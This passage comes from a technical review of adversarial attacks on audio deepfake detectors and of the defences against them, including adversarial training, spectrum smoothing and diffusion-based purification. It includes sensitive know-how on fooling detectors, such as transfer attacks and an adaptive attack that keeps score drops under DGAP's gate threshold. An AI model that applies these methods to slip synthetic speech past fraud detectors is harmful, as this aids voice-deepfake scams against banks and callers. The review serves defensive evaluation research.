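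Oddly, RawNet3's FAB perturbations had exactly the same effect at all three values of η. They may have been too small to matter even at η = 30, or their size may not have grown with η as it would on a linear detector. An error in the transfer test could also explain the identical results.

### Similar size or a shared front end?

Attacks transferred best between LCNN and SpecRNet, with an average EER of 32.4% in one direction and 20.0% in the other. Kawa and colleagues first suspected that this was because both detectors use an LFCC front end. They repeated the attacks with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC) and got comparable results, but they don't give the error rates. They conclude that attacks transfer better between detectors of similar size because detectors of different sizes learn different patterns.

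This test cannot rule out the front end as a cause of poor transfer. If both detectors switched front ends, they still shared one. If only one switched, the two front ends were still very similar, because MFCC and LFCC differ mainly in how they space the frequency bands. RawNet3's input differs much more, because it takes the waveform directly. RawNet3 also has a different architecture and 33 times as many parameters as LCNN, so any of these differences could explain its poor transfer.

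Similarity in size also can't explain why attacks transferred better in one direction than in the other, since it is the same in both directions between LCNN and SpecRNet. SpecRNet is probably the easier target, as it was in most of the white-box tests.

Liu and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the size explanation. Their larger LCNN has about 20 times as many parameters as either of the other two models, yet transfer worked in every pairing. All three models use the same log spectrum as input. They draw two conclusions:

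- The larger LCNN produces the most transferable perturbations, because it damaged the smaller models more than they damaged it.
- Similar architecture helps, because the larger LCNN's perturbations did more damage to the smaller LCNN than to SENet12, which is about the same size.

Both conclusions share the weakness of comparing different targets. The larger LCNN was the hardest of the three to fool with white-box PGD at the two smaller budgets, so perturbations from the small models might do less damage to it however good they were. The smaller LCNN was also easier to fool with PGD than SENet12 at every budget. Besides their architecture, the two LCNNs share a training loss that SENet12 does not use. A fairer test would compare perturbations from different sources on the same target.

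The result for the larger LCNN seems to contradict Demontis and colleagues' finding that simpler models usually make better sources, but regularisation may explain the difference. Demontis and colleagues controlled complexity partly through regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Liu and colleagues regularised their LCNNs heavily, so the larger one may have a smoother loss than expected for a model with ten million parameters.

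Other evidence suggests that the front end or the architecture affects transfer more than model size does. *D-CAPTCHA++* concludes that feature extraction hinders transfer between audio deepfake detectors. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Farooq, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tests a different kind of attack, which uses a generator network. This attack cut accuracy from 92% to 54% on larger and smaller versions of the source models, but only from 94% to 84% in the black-box tests.

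Speech recognition shows a similar pattern. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), perturbations transferred between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which both take the waveform as input, and raised the word error rate from 2% to as much as 19%. They did not transfer to Whisper, which takes a spectrogram. Whisper also has a different architecture and training method, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the front end either.

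Testing whether a perturbation computed on one detector fools another requires detectors that differ in one respect at a time. A small and a large version of the same network, each built once with an LFCC front end and once with a waveform front end, would meet this requirement.

### Singing detectors built on eight speech models

In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) run a broader test on 24 detectors of synthetic singing. Each detector combines one of eight pretrained speech models, used as a front end, with one of three classifiers. The attacker has no access to these detectors and computes perturbations on separate ones, which have a simpler classifier and were trained on another part of the same singing collection.

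The L-infinity budget is 0.01, ten times the largest FGSM budget in Kawa and colleagues' tests, and the attack may change only the parts of the spectrum above a certain level. The attack success rate on fakes ranged from 10.08% to 74.60% for PGD and from 12.71% to 80.72% for MI-FGSM, an iterated FGSM that adds momentum by carrying over part of the earlier gradients. Averaged over the three classifiers, the rates in per cent are:

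| Speech model in the target | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 46.5 | 63.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0, XLS-R | 14.7 | 25.7 |
| WavLM, base | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| WavLM, large | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| HuBERT, base | 60.5 | 69.1 |
| HuBERT, large | 33.4 | 17.6 |
| UniSpeech-SAT, base | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| UniSpeech-SAT, large | 55.1 | 43.5 |

Momentum made little difference overall, with MI-FGSM averaging 46% and PGD 49%. In all four families, the larger model was harder to fool with either attack, although XLS-R differs from the base version of wav2vec 2.0 in training data as well as size. The larger LCNN was also hard to fool.

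Sharing a speech model with the attacker did not make a target especially vulnerable. The attacker's detectors used the base version of wav2vec 2.0 and the large version of WavLM. PGD succeeded on an average of 52% of fakes, both against targets with those two models and against targets with HuBERT or UniSpeech-SAT. Fine-tuning may have changed the shared models enough to remove any advantage.

Liao and colleagues give two reasons for the uneven results. PGD and MI-FGSM maximise the loss on the attacker's detectors, so they may cross a boundary specific to those detectors without removing the traces of synthesis that other detectors can find. Both attacks also follow the strongest gradient direction, which may reflect what the attacker's detectors learned in fine-tuning rather than what all detectors have in common. Liao and colleagues call the second problem the "Linearity Trap".

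The first reason is consistent with the earlier evidence on transfer, but the evidence for the second is weak. They measured how much preserving the natural content of the singing conflicted with suppressing the traces of synthesis in four attacks, which did not include PGD or MI-FGSM. Their own attack had the least conflict and the highest success rate, but among the other three, the attack with the least conflict had the lowest success rate.

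### When the training data differ too

In the tests by Kawa and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Liao and colleagues, the attacker's detectors were trained on the same dataset as the target. An attacker targeting a commercial detector may not have its training data. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) measures how a difference in training data affects attacks on fake-image detectors. PGD succeeded in 99.6% of white-box attacks and 89.8% of attacks on a different model trained on the same data, but only 66.7% when the training data also differed. For FGSM, the figures were 71.7%, 56.5% and 49.2%.

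## Do adversarial training and input cleaning stop these attacks?

Both defences reduce the damage, but neither stops the attacks. Adversarial training cut LCNN's average EER under white-box attack from 78.7% to about 12.5%, but nearly quadrupled its error rate on ordinary speech. Recordings can also be cleaned with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in many small steps. This lowered AASIST's EER under PGD to about 5%, but the EER rose to 25% when the attacker took the cleaning into account.

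### Training on attacked speech

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training recordings. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small even after the worst perturbation within the budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max Loss(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, which the trainer solves approximately with an attack such as PGD. The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change, so the trainer has to keep recomputing the attacks.

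In 2020, Wu and colleagues were among the first to try adversarial training on spoofing detectors. They trained two convolutional networks, SENet and VGG, on clean log spectra and then on PGD examples. Accuracy under PGD attack rose from 48.32% to 92.40% for SENet and from 37.06% to 98.60% for VGG. Both networks stayed above 99.7% accuracy on clean speech.

The test was easy because its fakes came from the same generators as the training fakes and the attack was weak. This version of PGD has a fixed step size and keeps a step only if it brings the attack closer to its goal. After a rejected step, the point and gradient are unchanged, so PGD repeats the same step until its ten iterations run out.

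### Practising the hardest attacks more often

Training on one attack may not help against others, and some attacks are easier to learn. Kawa and colleagues therefore developed an adaptive method that picks the next attack based on how poorly the detector has performed against each. They applied it to LCNN, one of the two detectors weakest against FGSM and PGDL2.

The method keeps a list of weights w₀, w₁, …, w_N, which are the probabilities of choosing clean speech or one of N attacks. After training on choice i, it updates that weight using the loss:

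wᵢ ← (1/5) · min(lossᵢ, 1) + (4/5) · wᵢ

It then rescales every weight and averages it with a constant:

wₖ ← ½ · wₖ / (w₀ + … + w_N) + ½ · rₖ

The constant r₀ for clean speech is 1/3, and the attacks share the remaining 2/3 equally.

With three attacks and weights that start at these constants, PGDL2 has a probability of 22.2%. If the detector has a loss of 2 on PGDL2, the method clips the loss to 1 and raises the probability to 27.5%. If the loss is 0.05, the probability falls to 20.8%. Clipping and the 4/5 weight on the old value (momentum) stop one bad result from dominating training. The constants keep the probability of clean speech at 1/6 or higher and that of each attack at 1/9 or higher.

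Training from scratch had trouble converging, so Kawa and colleagues started from the ordinary LCNN and trained it for ten more epochs. They kept the epoch with the highest value of

(N + 1) · a₀ · a₁ · … · a_N / (a₀ + a₁ + … + a_N)

where a₀ is the accuracy on clean speech and the others are the accuracies under each attack. This favours even results. Four accuracies of 90% score 0.73, while three of 99% and one of 63% have the same average but score only 0.68.

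Of the four versions compared, the full method did best. Without the constants and momentum, it did worse than choosing attacks at random, because high losses early in training let one or a few attacks quickly dominate. With momentum alone, it did slightly better than random choice, and adding the constants clearly improved it. Kawa and colleagues attribute that improvement to the clean speech that the constants guarantee, but the constants also make the choice among attacks more even, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

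### What LCNN gained and what it cost

These are the retrained LCNN's white-box EERs in per cent, at the three levels used before:

| Attack | Average before retraining | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.3 | 9.85 | 10.79 | 11.44 |
| PGDL2 | 96.7 | 12.45 | 15.11 | 18.70 |
| FAB | 63.1 | 9.82 | 11.16 | 12.46 |

The nine results average 12.4%, although the average in the paper is 12.47%. PGDL2 remains the strongest attack, and the EER under it was still rising at the largest budget.

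After retraining, all three attacks do more damage with each increase in level. Before retraining, FGSM became weaker as its budget grew, and FAB's results barely changed with its overshoot. Retraining may have made LCNN's loss smoother, which would keep the gradient useful over a longer distance.

On clean speech, the EER rose from 2.27% to 8.82%, which Kawa and colleagues call satisfactory. At the EER threshold, however, a bank that receives 10,000 genuine calls would reject about 880 of them instead of 230.

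The benefit is much smaller when the attacker doesn't have access to LCNN. The average EER under transfer attacks from SpecRNet and RawNet3 fell only from 12.8% to 11.3%, and nine of the 18 results got worse. With FAB perturbations computed on RawNet3, the EER rose from 2.28% to about 9%, almost the same as the retrained detector's EER on clean speech, so the perturbations caused little of the increase.

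Whether retraining is worthwhile therefore depends on how common attacks are. We can estimate this roughly by treating the EERs as plain error rates, although each has its own threshold. If every attacker has access to LCNN and uses PGDL2 at the highest level, retraining reduces total errors once about 8% of recordings are attacked. If attackers have access only to SpecRNet and use the most damaging attack for each version of LCNN, that share rises to about a third.

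The reported tests also use the same three attacks and settings as the main benchmark, so they don't show how the retrained LCNN would perform against PGD with 50 steps, a larger perturbation budget or an attack absent from its training. The FAB results are particularly hard to interpret because the same overshoot may produce larger perturbations on the retrained detector.

### Four more detectors

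*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* retrained two of its raw-waveform and two of its spectrogram detectors on attacks with randomly chosen settings. Afterwards, the average EER under attack was 28% for the raw-waveform pair and 18% for the spectrogram pair. These averages combine FGSM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool with simple changes such as pitch shifting and added noise, so they don't show how well the training works against FGSM or PGD alone.

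Some detectors did better on attacked speech after retraining than they had on clean speech before it, which is surprising because an attack should make the task harder. On ASVspoof 2021, the spectrogram detector FFD had an EER of 25% on clean speech before retraining and 11% on attacked speech afterwards, while CORE, the other spectrogram detector, went from 26% to 12%. The extra training may have improved the detectors, or they may have learned to recognise traces of the attacks, which would help if the researchers had altered only the fakes. Testing the retrained detectors on clean speech would help to tell these explanations apart, but the paper doesn't report that.

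The improvement did not carry over to WaveFake, a dataset not used in training. There, FFD rose from 4% on clean speech to 25% on attacked speech, and CORE rose from 8% to 30%.

### Training on high frequencies only

*I Can Hear You* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports an initial study in which adversarial training on the waveform failed to make the RawNet3 detector more robust and reduced its performance on unattacked speech. The difference from the LCNN results could be due to the detector or the training method, since the adaptive method started from a trained detector and kept clean speech in the training data.

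Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to high frequencies. When they filtered out frequencies below a cut-off, RawNet3's performance did not drop markedly until the cut-off reached about 4,000 hertz for real speech and 6,000 for fakes. The detector was therefore relying on frequencies that contribute little to what listeners notice. They call these features imperceptible, which is an exaggeration, since most people can hear a tone of 6,000 hertz. Faint changes are easier to hide there, however.

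Their method, frequency-selective adversarial training, limits the training attacks to that range. It changes only the spectral magnitudes in a chosen frequency band, using several PGD-style sign steps, and rebuilds the waveform with the original phases. The detector then trains on the original and the attacked recording together, minimising

Loss(clean) + γ · Loss(attacked)

where γ sets the balance between them.

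Zhang and colleagues report that this improved performance by 30.4% against attacks on the spectrum and by 18.3% against attacks on the waveform, which the training had not included. The second result is more valuable because it suggests the protection extends to another kind of attack. Their explanation is that waveform perturbations also tend to be concentrated at high frequencies. If so, an attacker who knows about the training could move the perturbation to lower frequencies, though this would probably make it easier to hear.

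### Smoothing the spectrum

Input cleaning leaves the detector unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation before the recording reaches it. Wu and colleagues tested the simplest version, which replaces each value in the spectrum with the median, the mean or a weighted (Gaussian) mean of the values around it. These are the accuracies under PGD in per cent:

| Filter | SENet | VGG | Retrained SENet | Retrained VGG |
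|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.32 | 37.06 | 92.40 | 98.60 |
| Median | 82.00 | 92.72 | 93.74 | 98.96 |
| Mean | 82.39 | 93.95 | 93.76 | 99.24 |
| Gaussian | 78.93 | 84.39 | 83.72 | 87.22 |

The Gaussian filter made both retrained detectors worse, so it probably causes errors of its own. Wu and colleagues don't report how the filters affect clean speech.

They also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the smoothing. Suppose a filter averages three neighbouring values and an attack changes them by +1, −1 and +1. The middle value changes by only 1/3. If the attack changes all three by +1, the middle value changes by 1. An attacker who includes the filter in the gradient calculation will find such smooth patterns, because the mean and Gaussian filters are linear and gradients pass through them easily.

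### Probe, gate, purify

Kayhan and Yan use a diffusion model instead of a fixed filter. They convert the recording to a spectrogram x in decibels and mix it with random noise:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. When the same random noise is added to an attacked spectrogram and the original, the difference between them shrinks to √a times its original size, and the noise masks much of what remains. The model then removes the noise step by step, producing a spectrogram like those in its training data. Kayhan and Yan started with an image generator and trained it further on 55,001 spectrogram sections from real and fake speech.

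More noise removes more of the perturbation, but it also removes the faint traces of synthesis that the detector needs. Their system, Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification (DGAP), therefore saves strong cleaning for suspicious recordings:

1. **Probe.** Clean the recording lightly and measure how far the detector's score falls.
2. **Gate.** If the fall is unusually large compared with that for unattacked recordings, flag the recording. Otherwise, give the original to the detector.
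3. **Purify.** Clean flagged recordings strongly and give the result to the detector.

For example, an attack might raise a fake's score from −4 to 3, and light cleaning might lower it to −1. The 4-point drop reveals the attack. Real speech that scores 3 might score 2.9 after the same cleaning, so it would still pass.

The next table compares EERs, in per cent, for three defences: DGAP, DiffPure, which applies the same diffusion model at one strength to every recording, and quantisation, which rounds the samples to coarse steps. Without a defence, the EERs were between 21% and 62% under these attacks.

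| Detector | Defence | Clean | PGD, L-infinity | PGDL2 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | DGAP | 1.83 | 4.25 | 5.00 | 2.08 |
| AASIST | DiffPure | 4.11 | 9.17 | 10.42 | 5.75 |
| AASIST | Quantisation | 4.08 | 4.08 | 5.42 | 7.00 |
| RawGAT-ST | DGAP | 1.67 | 4.33 | 4.58 | 1.61 |
| RawGAT-ST | DiffPure | 3.17 | 9.25 | 12.04 | 2.97 |
| RawGAT-ST | Quantisation | 2.17 | 9.16 | 19.26 | 15.35 |
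| Res-TSSDNet | DGAP | 2.83 | 19.37 | 15.68 | 21.40 |
| Res-TSSDNet | DiffPure | 4.50 | 26.26 | 21.46 | 27.86 |
| Res-TSSDNet | Quantisation | 8.33 | 17.43 | 12.71 | 54.29 |

DGAP adds less than one percentage point to each detector's clean EER. It succeeds mainly because of its gate, which limits strong cleaning to flagged recordings. In a separate test under L-infinity PGD, AASIST's EER was 9.3% with the gate and 24.4% when every recording received strong cleaning.

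DGAP works less well on Res-TSSDNet, where the gate also flags 24% of unattacked recordings. The cleaning keeps the phase of the attacked recording, so it doesn't remove any part of the perturbation in the phase. This might matter because all three detectors take the waveform as input. Kayhan and Yan also chose the noise levels and the gate's threshold using the same three attacks they tested, though on different recordings.

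Processing is also too slow to screen a live phone call. On a workstation graphics card, an unattacked recording takes 8 to 15 seconds on average and an attacked one takes 31 to 52 seconds.

### When the attacker knows about the cleaning

An attacker who knows about DGAP needs a perturbation that fools the whole system, including the gate. Computing gradients through the diffusion model takes a lot of computation, so Kayhan and Yan's attack runs the full defence to get a score, then computes the gradient as if the defence had returned its input unchanged. The defence is random, so the attack averages the gradients from eight runs at each step. Kayhan and Yan run L-infinity PGD for 20 steps on 120 fakes, with the same budget as before.

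They attacked the other defences in a similar way, without averaging over runs for those that have no randomness. They left out WavePurifier, another diffusion-based defence, because attacking it would have taken too much computation. These are some of the results, as EERs in per cent:

| Defence | AASIST, clean | AASIST, attacked | RawGAT-ST, clean | RawGAT-ST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 64.17 | 0.83 | 23.33 |
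| DGAP | 0.00 | 25.00 | 0.83 | 13.33 |
| DiffPure | 2.50 | 26.67 | 4.17 | 14.17 |
| Quantisation | 3.33 | 16.67 | 0.83 | 20.00 |
| Band-pass filter | 1.67 | 23.33 | 1.67 | 14.17 |

The attack worked mostly by getting past the gate. DGAP flagged only about a third of attacked recordings, compared with more than 90% when the attacker didn't know about it. The attack kept the fall in score just below the threshold, so most fakes did not receive strong cleaning.

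On AASIST, rounding protects better than DGAP. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP beats DiffPure and the band-pass filter under attack by one fake out of 120, so its real advantage there is its lower error rate on clean audio.

A stronger attack would probably do more damage. RawGAT-ST needed 100 PGD steps even without a defence, and this attack used 20. The attack also computes its gradient as if cleaning did nothing, which is a crude approximation when strong cleaning changes a recording considerably. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or more runs per step could weaken the defence further.

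### What a sound test needs

A defence can fail in ways that a quick test won't reveal, such as gradient masking. A convincing test would have at least these features:

- The attacker computes the perturbation on the complete defended system, with its retrained weights and any cleaning steps.
- The attacks include some that the defenders did not use for training or tuning, and at least one that needs no gradient.
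- The testers increase the number of steps until the results stop changing, and increase the budget until the defence fails.
- The results include clean speech and give separate error rates for real and fake recordings at a fixed threshold.

Kayhan and Yan come closest on the first point, because they attack the complete system and report the result even though it makes their defence look worse. However, they report EERs for the defended detectors rather than error rates at a fixed threshold, and they don't try an attack that needs no gradient. Kawa and colleagues attack the retrained LCNN with its own gradients and report the clean error rate, but they test no new attacks or larger budgets. Zhang and colleagues test a kind of attack that was absent from training, but readers can't tell from the 18.3% improvement how many fakes still get through.

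Wu and colleagues' smoothing results don't meet the first condition because their attacker doesn't know about the filter. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* doesn't state whether the attacks were recomputed on the retrained detectors. If the perturbations came from the original detectors, the results show only that the retrained detectors resist those perturbations.

Even a thorough test can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, propose a statistical guarantee instead. Let Z be the probability of "bona fide" that a detector gives to a real recording after a random change, such as added noise. The detector is wrong when Z is below ½. For any negative number t,

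probability of an error ≤ average of e^(t(Z − ½))

because the quantity being averaged is above 1 whenever the detector is wrong and never below 0. The method estimates this average from many random changes and adds a safety margin, which gives an upper limit on the error rate that holds with high probability.

That limit applies to random changes, whereas FGSM, PGD and FAB search for the rare changes that cause errors. A detector guaranteed to have a very low error rate under random noise could therefore still misclassify almost every recording under FGSM.
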